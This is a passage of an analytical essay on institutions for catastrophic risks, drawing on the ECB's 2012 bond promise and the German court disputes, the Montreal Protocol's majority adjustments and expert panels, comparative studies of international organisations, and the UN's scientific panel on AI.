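In July 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro and repay their debts in weaker currencies. Such fears can be partly self-fulfilling, because they raise the interest rates governments pay, which makes default more likely. Suppose a safe loan pays 2% and investors would lose half their money in a default. If they think the chance of default within a year is 2%, they need an interest rate of about 3% to break even. If they think it is 10%, they need 7.4%. For a government whose debt equals a year's national income, the higher rate would eventually add over 4% of that income to its annual interest bill.

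On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told investors in London that within its mandate "the ECB is ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro" (Draghi (2012), in *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*). The Governing Council announced a bond-buying programme a week later and settled its terms on 6 September, 42 days after the speech. Currency Thoughts' *ECB Fleshes Out a New Facility to Buy Sovereign Bonds* (2012) reported one dissenter. This was Jens Weidmann, president of the Bundesbank, who thought the purchases came too close to printing money for governments. He could have stopped the programme if the Council had needed consensus.

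The treaty forbids the ECB to buy bonds directly from governments, so the ECB promised to buy them from investors instead. Its *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set no limit on the amount but restricted purchases mainly to bonds maturing in one to three years. A country would first have to accept a programme of reforms from the euro area's rescue funds, which governments controlled. The ECB's Governing Council kept full discretion over when to start and stop buying.

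Spain's ten-year borrowing cost had reached a record 7.6% that week and fell to 7% after the speech, according to a news report reposted by Trading All Markets (2012). It was a little above 5% by the end of the year and near 4% a year later. Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza, two of whom worked for the ECB, estimated in 2014 that the announcements cut Italian and Spanish two-year rates by about two percentage points and hardly changed French and German ones. The ECB has never bought a bond under the programme. Investors believed the promise because the ECB creates euros and so cannot run out of them.

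Euro-area governments also deserve some of the credit. In June 2012 their leaders had already agreed to create a common bank supervisor, and Chancellor Angela Merkel backed Draghi despite the Bundesbank's opposition. If she had opposed him publicly, investors might have doubted that Germany would stay in the euro, and the ECB could not have removed that doubt by spending money.

### Review in the Gauweiler case

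Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the German parliament, and thousands of others complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that the ECB had gone beyond its mandate. Most of the judges were inclined to agree, but in January 2014 they asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling, the first time they had done so.

The European judges upheld the programme in June 2015, 33 months after the ECB had settled its terms. They accepted that the ECB needs broad discretion on technical questions that divide economists, but said it must give reasons and do no more than its aim requires. It also had to avoid making its purchases so predictable that investors could buy new bonds knowing the ECB would take them. The German judges accepted the ruling in 2016. The review did not slow the ECB down, because its promise to buy bonds stayed in force throughout. The judges in the Kadi case had similarly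 allowed assets to be frozen before a hearing. But if the programme had been unlawful, the ruling would have come long after the crisis had eased.

### The German ruling of May 2020

The next dispute was over a much larger programme that the ECB did use. From March 2015, the ECB and the national central banks bought government bonds to raise inflation, which was then near zero. By spring 2020 they held more than €2 trillion of these bonds. The European Court of Justice upheld the programme in December 2018.

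On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court rejected that ruling by seven votes to one. It said the European judges had examined the programme so superficially that their ruling did not bind Germany. In the court's view, the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's benefits against its effects on savers, house prices and government budgets, which are the kinds of effects Follesdal and Hix had in mind. If the ECB did not show this within three months, the Bundesbank, the largest buyer, would have to stop taking part.

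The ECB could hardly obey the German Constitutional Court's ruling, since the treaty forbids it to take instructions from any outside body, and it answers to the European Court of Justice rather than to national courts. Instead, the Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of the purchases at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass documents, some confidential, to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament declared by a large majority that this was enough. The purchases continued throughout, and in April 2021 the Constitutional Court refused requests to enforce its ruling further.

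The European Commission then began legal action against Germany for defying the EU's highest court. It dropped the case in December 2021, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law and do what it could to prevent another such ruling. It is unclear how the government could prevent one, since the judges are independent.

The settlement required little more from the ECB than an explanation. Majone had argued in 1998 that making regulators give reasons was the simplest way to hold them to account, and the episode supports his argument. The dispute damaged the courts more than the ECB. Poland's prime minister praised the German ruling, and in October 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal, which his party had filled with allies, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution.

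### Trust in the ECB

Before the 2008 financial crisis, about half of people in the euro area told Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, that they tended to trust the ECB. By 2013 and 2014 the share had fallen to about a third, and in Spain it was below a quarter. The euro-area share had recovered to around 40% by 2019 and was mostly between 40% and 50% from then to 2025.

Trust in the ECB was lowest after Draghi's promise had brought borrowing costs down. Unemployment in the euro area was about 12%, and people judged the ECB by the conditions they could see. The ECB had also joined the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund in negotiating spending cuts with countries that needed rescue. Majone had written in 2005 that the ECB's legitimacy problems looked manageable, because anyone could check its performance against the inflation figures. In *From Regulatory State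 to a Democratic Default* (2014), he was much gloomier about the whole monetary union. He cited Ireland, whose budget plans had reached a committee of the German parliament in 2011 before the Irish parliament saw them.

Low trust did not stop the ECB from working. Banks had to follow its rules whatever the public thought. More than 60% of people in the euro area supported the euro even at the worst point, and more than 80% did by 2025. Many people apparently wanted to keep the currency despite having little trust in the ECB.

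### What a body for catastrophic risks could copy

Democracies neglect distant dangers for some of the same reasons that they tolerate inflation. González-Ricoy surveys proposals to let independent bodies make decisions that affect future generations in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*. By contrast, *The crisis of long-termism* (2025) argues that the ECB and other EU institutions long justified their independence by claiming to be far-sighted, and that this claim looks outdated now that so much of government is a response to emergencies. But independence also helped the ECB respond to an emergency in 2012, because it already had its powers and its members could use them without consulting 17 parliaments.

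Long fixed terms, published reasons and court review after an urgent decision could all work in other bodies. A body whose files were too dangerous to publish could share them confidentially, an approach that helped to end the German dispute.

The measurable target would be much harder to copy. Inflation figures appear every month, and everyone could see that the ECB had missed its target when euro-area inflation passed 10% in October 2022. By contrast, a body that halved a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would need nearly 600 years without one before that record was 20 times as likely as it would have been had the risk stayed at 1%. Governments would have to judge the body by substitutes, such as how many laboratories pass inspection or how quickly it responds in drills, and these could improve while the danger grew.

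The theory of tying one's hands also applies differently between rivals. Italy gains from low inflation whether or not its neighbours have it, but a country that stops a dangerous weapons programme may be worse off unless its rivals stop too, as the United States and the Soviet Union both feared in 1946. An independent body might solve this problem, but only if it could inspect all the rivals.

The ECB also relies on a union that existed long before it. The union's members trade freely, share a supreme court and don't expect to fight one another, and leaving the euro would put their citizens' savings at risk. Latvia obeyed the ruling on its governor, and Germany, with the largest economy in the EU, settled its dispute by exchanging documents. A body for catastrophic risks would have to give orders to states such as the United States, China and Russia, which accept no common court and keep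 nuclear weapons partly because of one another.

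## The Montreal Protocol: expert panels and binding majority decisions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty that protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its 198 members include every UN member state and the European Union. Other members can tighten the treaty's limits without the agreement of the United States, China and Russia, even though these three countries accept no common court.

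The main threat was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs drift upwards for years until sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues calculated in 2009 that, without controls, two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

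### Tightening limits without new signatures

Article 2(9) of the treaty lets the parties make an "adjustment", a change to the limits or deadlines for a chemical that the treaty already covers. All parties must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and they must first seek consensus. If that fails, the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, lets them decide "as a last resort" by a two-thirds vote. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The decision normally binds every party six months after the UN notifies them. No parliament has to ratify it, and there is no opt-out like the one in WHO's health regulations. A party that objects can only leave the whole treaty, which none has done. It must give a year's notice, and it can do so only after at least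 four years under the treaty's obligations.

Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustment replaced the original goal for the main CFCs, a 50% cut by 1999, with a complete phase-out in richer countries by 2000. It took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, took effect 17 months after the adjustment. By the end of 1992, another adjustment had moved the CFC deadline from 2000 to 1996.

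The gap was wider for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), governments negotiated for seven years before agreeing in October 2016 to cut HFC use by 80% to 85% over the following decades. The amendment took effect in January 2019, and 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it by October 2026. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. By contrast, when the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs by ten years in 2007, they needed only about six months from the first proposals. They could use an adjustment because HCFCs, another group of CFC substitutes, were already on the list.

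### Two majorities, and perhaps no votes

The treaty originally required changes to be approved by two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The United States and Western Europe used most of the world's CFCs, so together they could have blocked any change. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with the double majority, which gave developing countries a formal say as a group.

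The double majority now mostly protects the richer group. About 150 of the 198 parties count as developing countries. If everyone voted, 67 of them, fewer than half their group, could defeat an adjustment under the two-thirds rule alone. The other 50 or so could easily be outvoted under that rule, but requiring a majority of their group lets about 25 of them block a proposal. The group majorities matter more to developing countries when many of their delegates are absent. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the double majority still keeps decision costs well below those of unanimity.

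Histories of the treaty describe consensus as the normal practice and rarely, if ever, mention a vote on an adjustment. The possibility of a vote may still have helped to produce that consensus. A government that expects to lose a binding vote does better to bargain for money or a later deadline, as China did over HCFCs in 2007. The threat of a vote is weaker with an amendment, because an outvoted government can decline to ratify it. India and Saudi Arabia were among the states that held up formal talks on HFCs for years, and the final deal's limits apply to India, Pakistan and the Gulf states only from 2028, four years later than for most developing countries. But HFCs were also a harder subject than chemicals that everyone had already agreed to control, so the voting rule cannot explain the whole difference in speed.

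### Engineers from the regulated industries

Governments must review the limits at least every four years, using expert assessments. One panel covers atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and a third the technology and costs of replacing the chemicals. Hundreds of scientists write and review the scientific assessment. The four co-chairs of the latest assessment work in Britain, the United States and Rwanda, according to the US atmospheric agency's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (NOAA, 2026).

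The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees are more unusual because many members come from the industries that the treaty regulates. Governments nominate them, but they serve as individuals, and the panel aims to draw about half its members from developing countries. An engineer who designs refrigerators knows better than a diplomat whether a new coolant works, but she may also exaggerate the difficulty of giving up the old one, or the merits of a substitute that her employer sells. Under rules that the parties adopted in 2012, members must disclose their interests every year, and those with a serious conflict must stay out of the work it affects. Having members from different employers probably also helps, since those whose companies sell substitutes have reason to correct rivals who call the change impossible.

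Governments make the final decisions after the panels advise them, most visibly on funding. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments agreed on $695 million in November 2026, of which only $360 million was new. The total is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate and well below the $965 million for the previous three years. But the Fund was carrying over $335 million in unspent money, so a shortage of money was evidently not the only thing slowing the work.

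### Money, trade and patience

In 1990 China and India were outside the treaty and planned to bring refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people. They objected that rich countries had caused the damage and would now sell them the expensive substitutes. In response, the parties meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to the substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

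Seven developing countries and seven others run the Fund, and its decisions also need a majority of each group if consensus fails. It has spent more than $4 billion, including $150 million to close China's CFC factories. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the original targets. Because of this delay, factories that could still legally make CFCs supplied smugglers, who sold the chemicals in countries that had banned them.

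The treaty made staying out expensive by banning trade in the listed chemicals with non-members. From the early 1990s, the ban also covered products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year by exporting refrigerators and would have to spend $20 million a year to make them without CFCs. It gains by joining once members buy more than a fifth of its exports, and each new member brings other countries closer to that point. South Korea, a large exporter, joined in 1992. The trade bans pressured states as much as they persuaded them, and Buchanan and Keohane would give less weight to consent from a state that could not afford to refuse. The Fund makes this pressure easier to defend because members used it to help poorer states pay for the changes members demanded.

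The treaty treats most violations as problems to solve. A government that expects to miss a target can report itself to a committee of ten parties, which works out a timetable with it and can recommend aid. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours warned that they would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties overrode Russia's objections and offered help on condition that it reported its progress and limited its exports. Foreign donors then paid to shut Russia's CFC plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Suspending Russia's trading rights might have punished it more, but would also have made smuggling more attractive.

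### What the atmosphere shows

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere recovers much more slowly because some CFCs last for a century. Since about 2000, the level of these chemicals over Antarctica has fallen roughly a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It cites the 2022 assessment, which expects ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world.

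Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to close somewhat later than previously estimated, by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026) attributed its size to unusual winds and estimated that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

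A more lasting concern is that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. It instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The magazine was reporting on *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026), in which Reimann, Western and colleagues estimate that the leaks could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by six to 11 years. They put that recovery at around 2073, far later than WMO's 2040, apparently because they measure it differently.

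The most serious known breach came to light in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019, scientists used monitors in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. China raided factories and tightened its controls. Global emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes a year to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the rise. Much of the CFC-11 still being emitted leaks from old foam and equipment.

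Scientists discovered the breach by measuring the air, about six years after it began. The treaty's reporting system had missed it because it relies on figures from governments. Scientists could trace the emissions only because monitors happened to be downwind, and large parts of the world still have no monitors nearby. In November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on arrangements for new stations. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions exceed what countries report, but only encouraged governments to share data voluntarily.

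### Was the problem easy?

Sceptics argue, with good evidence, that the ozone treaty worked because the problem was easy. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and could hope to sell the substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost, so the US had good reason to act alone. A government has less reason to give up nuclear weapons alone, because it may lose its security.

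The problem looked harder at the time. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because nobody would pay more for them, and Britain and France resisted deep cuts until after the treaty was agreed. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the treaty and its technology panel helped create the alternatives. The deadlines guaranteed a market, and engineers on the panel's committees learned from one another what worked. The substitutes also had to be chemically possible, and where no good replacement exists, the treaty makes allowances. In July 2026, delegates were still discussing the use of the fire suppressant halon 1301 in aircraft, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

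Business interests also helped with HFCs. Donald Trump signed the American law to cut them in 2020, the year he first began withdrawing from WHO. He signed the law at the request of industry groups, according to a campaigner quoted in Bartels's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*. American firms had patents on the replacements.

The trade ban depends heavily on the nature of the problem. It works because CFCs went into goods that countries wanted to export, and customs officers can test a refrigerator for them. A state that builds a weapon for its own use has no exports of that weapon to lose. The Fund was affordable because switching was cheap, at well over $100 million a year for the whole developing world. Patience with violators was safe because the damage builds up slowly. Six years of extra CFC-11 emissions equaled about one month of world CFC production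 at its 1980s peak, and natural processes will eventually remove them. An engineered virus released from a laboratory could do irreversible harm before a committee had agreed on a timetable.

Negotiators could write the adjustment rule, the double majority and the regular expert reviews into a treaty on almost any hazard. Getting governments to accept them can be hard. The climate talks, for example, have an expert panel, annual meetings and several funds, but governments have never agreed on a general voting rule, partly because oil exporters have insisted on consensus. In the ozone treaty, states agreed in advance to accept majority decisions on a short list of chemicals that few of them made. They might accept the same rule more readily for a list of dangerous pathogens, which most countries don't work with, than for nuclear material or anything else their defence depends on.

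## Studies across many international organisations

Researchers cannot tell from the history of the ozone treaty alone which of its features made it work, so they have tried to separate such causes by comparing dozens of organisations. If governments have to trade legitimacy for effectiveness, organisations whose members give up their vetoes and let officials work independently should get more done and people should trust them less, but only some of the evidence fits this prediction.

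### Giving up a veto or giving up a task

Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation to officials or judges from pooling, in which governments accept collective votes that no single government can veto. The ozone treaty's adjustment rule pools a lot of authority but delegates very little. WHO's power to declare an emergency involves delegation without pooling.

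Hooghe and Marks measured delegation and pooling from the written rules of about 70 organisations. Those with many members had more of both. Those that dealt with many subjects had more delegation but less pooling, probably because it is harder for a government to guess what a majority might do to it in a body that could take up anything than in one that regulates refrigerants. If the same is true of catastrophic risks, governments would accept majority votes more readily in separate bodies for pathogens or nuclear material than in one council for every global danger. Written rules are only a rough guide to how organisations make decisions, though, since many bodies that are allowed to vote hardly ever do.

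### Majority votes and the number of decisions

Most international organisations do not give every member a veto. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 266 organisations in 2004, of which 44% used majority votes, 18% used weighted votes and 35% required unanimity or consensus.

Their own study covers tens of thousands of decisions by the main governing bodies of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. Because the EU takes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission only about a dozen, they compared each organisation with its own past. On their long-term index, a score of 1 means that output matches the average of all earlier years. Moving from a low level of majority voting (the lower quartile) to a high one (the upper quartile) raised the score by 0.14. When the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting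 in the EU in 2009, they would have predicted a rise of 0.05. The actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 more decisions.

Delegation had the opposite effect. Organisations that gave more power to officials and courts tended to produce fewer decisions. For the Whaling Commission in 1991, a similar move from low to high delegation would have meant four resolutions instead of six. Sommerer and colleagues checked whether officials had taken over decisions that governments used to make, and found little sign of it. The effect appeared where governments had delegated agenda-setting or dispute settlement, perhaps because they then spent time monitoring the people they had empowered.

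Sommerer and colleagues also looked at how far each organisation let campaign groups, businesses and scientists into its meetings. Wider access was associated with fewer decisions where governments had kept most of their vetoes, but with more decisions where majority voting was strongest. Outsiders may bring useful information and support, but these achieve little if one government can still block the result. This is some evidence against a simple trade-off between wide participation and the ability to make decisions.

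The finding on majority voting is fairly fragile. It loses statistical significance if the researchers stop adjusting for events that affected every organisation in the same year, or for lasting differences between organisations. Politics can also matter far more than rules. The Security Council became much more productive in the 1990s because the Cold War had ended, although its voting rules had not changed.

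A more serious limitation for catastrophic risks is that the study counts only decisions governments make together. It leaves out emergency declarations by WHO's Director-General, for example, so its finding that delegation reduces output is weak evidence about a body whose officials are supposed to act alone. It also counts a trivial resolution the same as a treaty.

An international body may make more decisions without reducing the problem it was set up to address. Governments have produced climate agreements for 30 years, but partly by lowering their ambitions, as Tallberg and colleagues observe. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. Countries mostly meet these targets, but the targets together are too weak to achieve the agreement's goals.

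### Independence on paper and in practice

*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) comes closer to measuring results. Lall used donor governments' published ratings of 54 organisations they fund, a total of 293 yearly scores. The donors judged whether each organisation delivered what it promised, managed its money well and learned from its mistakes. Lall also surveyed senior officials about how much freedom they had in practice, and compared their answers with the freedom their organisation's written rules gave them.

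An organisation's independence in practice, rather than its formal independence, predicted good ratings. Lall would expect a one-standard-deviation increase in practical independence to move an average organisation from the middle of the ranking to the 74th percentile. The same increase in formal independence would move it only to the 52nd.

Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* illustrates the difference with two food agencies in Rome. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) both have nearly universal membership, and each had about 4,000 staff. The FAO's constitution lets its head propose the work programme and lets members decide by majority vote. In practice, committees of national delegates propose the programme, and members decide almost everything by consensus. After the Second World War, food exporters blocked a plan by FAO officials for a world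 food reserve because they feared lower prices. WFP officials have much more freedom in practice. In the ratings Lall used, the WFP ranked eighth of 50 organisations, and the FAO ranked fifth from the bottom.

The comparison may partly reflect the kinds of work the organisations do. It is easier to count the people who received food than to show that advice on farming reduced hunger. Lall's statistics fit this explanation, since officials who run field operations or distribute money have more independence than those who help governments reach agreements. Officials who check whether states keep their promises may also have somewhat less independence than average, though that result is uncertain. A body for catastrophic risks would probably spend much of its time on agreements and checking, neither of which is associated with greater independence.

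Governments may also give more freedom to organisations that already perform well. Lall estimated the effects in both directions and found that independence and performance strengthen each other, with independence having the more consistent effect. To separate the two effects, he had to assume that an organisation's partners and field tasks improve its ratings only by making it more independent. He had warned in an earlier article that partners might improve results directly, by supplying skills or money that an organisation lacks. If they do, his method overstates the effect of independence.

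Lall found that donor ratings agreed moderately well with surveys in developing countries, which reduces the concern that the ratings favour organisations that serve rich countries. A larger problem here is that only about 6% of his organisations deal with security. Most provide aid, health care or development loans, which the recipient governments usually want. States may be less willing to accept independence in a body that inspects them.

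Organisations could be independent and still have strong oversight. Among those with similar freedom, organisations with stronger rules on openness, outside inspection and evaluation had better ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in such oversight raised an average organisation to about the 60th percentile. The evidence was clearest for openness and inspection, and too uncertain to show whether formal participation in decisions helped. This fits Schmidt's view that a fair and open procedure is valuable, and suggests that such a procedure need not make results much worse.

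### What treaties achieve

Ratings of organisations rely on judgement. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, instead looked for measured changes in the problems that treaties address, such as pollution or human rights abuses. They found 224 studies and combined 199 estimates from 82 of them, covering the effects of 53 treaties.

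Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

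Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. This probably doesn't contradict Lall's findings on openness, because Lall studied whether outsiders could examine an organisation's own staff and projects, while treaty reporting rules mostly require governments to describe their own conduct. A government that breaks a treaty can leave the breach out of its report, as happened with the illegal production of CFC-11.

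Expelling a state from a trade agreement takes away its access to markets, but expelling it from a weapons inspection agreement could give it what it wants by ending the inspections. The most useful penalties would hurt the state while keeping inspectors in place, which is hard to arrange when the state can respond by expelling them.

Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties tended to have weaker effects when more countries had negotiated them. One explanation is that negotiators weakened the text to satisfy everyone. Another, which Poirier suggested in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, is that small groups of countries may be more alike to begin with. If large groups weaken the text, starting with fewer countries should produce a better treaty. But if small groups succeed because their members already agree, excluding the difficult countries would only lose those whose behaviour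 matters most.

The average may also understate how well treaties work. To combine studies of very different outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues converted the results to a statistic that depends on both the size of an effect and how precisely it was measured. A treaty that reduced a harm by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, would score 4, while one that reduced it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, would score only 2. A treaty's effect is also hard to estimate when every country has joined, since no outsiders remain for comparison. The best evidence that the ozone treaty worked, for example, comes from chemistry and measurements of the air.

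Tallberg and colleagues judge organisations more favourably than Hoffman and colleagues judge treaties. They conclude that organisations working on security, trade, development and human rights have often reduced the problems they deal with, though rarely as much as intended. Organisations can do things that treaties alone cannot. For example, Lall cites good evidence that the UN's diplomacy and peacekeeping have reduced armed conflict.

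### Strong powers for easier problems

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because states choose which bodies to make strong. States may grant strong powers mainly where they already agree, so a comparison can credit the powers with success that came from the agreement. Suppose there are 100 bodies, half with easy problems and half with hard ones. Weak bodies solve 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and strong powers add ten percentage points to each rate. If states give strong powers to 40 of the bodies with easy problems and ten of those with hard ones, the results look like this:

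| Bodies | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with strong powers | 36 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 78% |
| 50 with weak powers | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 32% |

The strong bodies appear to do better by 46 points, but their powers account for only ten of those points. Giving the same powers to a body with a hard problem would therefore raise its success by much less than 46 points.

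Political scientists have argued about whether a promise to the International Monetary Fund changes how governments behave. In 2000 Beth Simmons reported that governments generally kept a promise not to restrict certain foreign payments. Five years later Jana von Stein argued that the governments most likely to make the promise would have behaved that way anyway, and that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that an effect remained when they compared governments that had made the promise with similar ones that had not.

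The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that founding treaties are more likely to include vetoes or exit clauses when the founding members differ greatly in power. Bodies with vetoes may therefore do badly partly because their members were unequal and suspicious from the start, and removing the veto would not remove that suspicion. The article also reports that vetoes and exit clauses tend to substitute for each other. The United States has a veto in the Security Council but had none in WHO, where it reserved a right to leave and eventually used it.

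Sommerer and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing each organisation with its own past, which removes fixed differences between organisations. But governments may adopt majority voting just when they have begun to agree more, in which case output would have risen anyway. Bias can also make a strong body look weaker than it is, because states sometimes demand strict enforcement where they expect cheating, as they do with nuclear material, and the body then has a very hard problem to solve.

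### What people think of international bodies

Tallberg and colleagues found that average public confidence in international organisations was moderate and slightly higher than confidence in national governments. Confidence in the UN and the EU fell around 2010 and later recovered. The public and political leaders tended to prefer organisations that protect people to those that manage the economy. This preference might help a body set up to prevent catastrophes.

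Surveys of confidence cannot show what causes it, because someone who dislikes an organisation may also assume that it is unfair and ineffective. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg therefore ran an experiment in four countries, published in the *Review of International Studies* in 2019. They gave people descriptions of international organisations working on economic, security or climate policy, and varied the organisations' procedures and results. Both procedure and performance affected whether people saw an organisation as legitimate. People responded to expertise as well as to democratic participation and fairness, so an expert body can earn some legitimacy through its expertise. More of these qualities made a difference in economic policy than in security policy, and the fewest did in climate policy.

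Participants could easily approve of a fair procedure because the case was imaginary and they faced no loss, such as the closure of a laboratory in their town. They would also hear about a real decision through politicians and the press. In another experiment, in Britain, Germany and the United States, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that criticism changed people's views of international organisations more than praise did. Messages from governments and campaign groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves. This is consistent with WHO's failure to dispel fears about its amended rules in 2025.

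Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared how much confidence leaders and the public had in six international organisations, including the UN and WHO. They surveyed people in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States between 2017 and 2019. Leaders had more confidence than the public in all six organisations, and this gap appeared in four of the five countries. Treaty negotiators may therefore overestimate how much support a treaty will have at home. But Tallberg and colleagues point out that a similar gap exists for national governments, so the public's distance from international organisations does not explain all of it.

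These surveys measure the opinions of people who mostly know little about the organisations. Inspectors may depend more on a government's consent, which can disappear while public opinion stays the same. Iran, for example, suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the bombing of June 2025, which no survey of average confidence in the agency would have predicted.

### What happens when a body loses support

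In *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022), Thomas Sommerer, Hans Agné, Fariborz Zelli and Bart Bes tested whether organisations that lose legitimacy also lose money, members and authority. They used media reports of public attacks on 32 organisations between 1985 and 2020 to identify periods of crisis. Some organisations had no crises. Of those that did, some became weaker afterwards and others stronger, depending partly on who had attacked them and how the organisation was set up.

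A crisis can strengthen an organisation because critics often want to improve it rather than abolish it. The Security Council gave people on its sanctions list an ombudsperson after the Kadi cases, and WHO gained new legal powers after SARS. The study's main weakness is that it relies on the media, since journalists write most about organisations that already matter and may overlook a government that quietly stops paying or cooperating.

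Members seldom leave altogether. In a 2019 article, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. Nationalism at home did not explain most of these exits. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy differed from that of other members, or when other states had already left. However, which member leaves probably matters more than how members behave on average. When the United States left WHO, the organisation lost only one member, but that member was its largest source of money.

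### Disasters too rare to count

Comparisons like those above could hardly detect whether a body prevents catastrophes. Suppose researchers could watch 30 bodies for 32 years, as Sommerer and colleagues did, and each body guarded against a different catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening in any year. If half of the bodies had strong powers that halved this risk, the 15 weak bodies would have 4.8 catastrophes on average and the 15 strong ones 2.4. With numbers this small, there would still be about a 24% chance that the strong bodies had at least as many catastrophes as the weak ones. In reality there are far fewer than 30 such bodies, and researchers would have to wait for catastrophes to happen.

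Smaller incidents are easier to study. If weak bodies had 40 laboratory accidents in a year and strong ones had 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Researchers could also compare how quickly governments report outbreaks or how often nuclear material goes missing. But a body may be good at preventing accidents and bad at stopping someone who intends to cause harm. The inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s, for example, would have done well in a study of missing fuel, but they did not detect the government's secret weapons programme.

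## The UN scientific panel on AI: expert advice without powers

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to tell governments what researchers know about artificial intelligence, including how well people can control it. The panel cannot give orders, inspect a laboratory or declare an emergency, and governments decide for themselves what to do.

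### Forty experts on one list

In September 2024, governments promised in the Pact for the Future to set up the Panel, and the UN General Assembly adopted its terms without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's main task is an annual report that pulls together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It can also issue briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can report that a product's safeguard doesn't work but can't recommend that governments ban the product.

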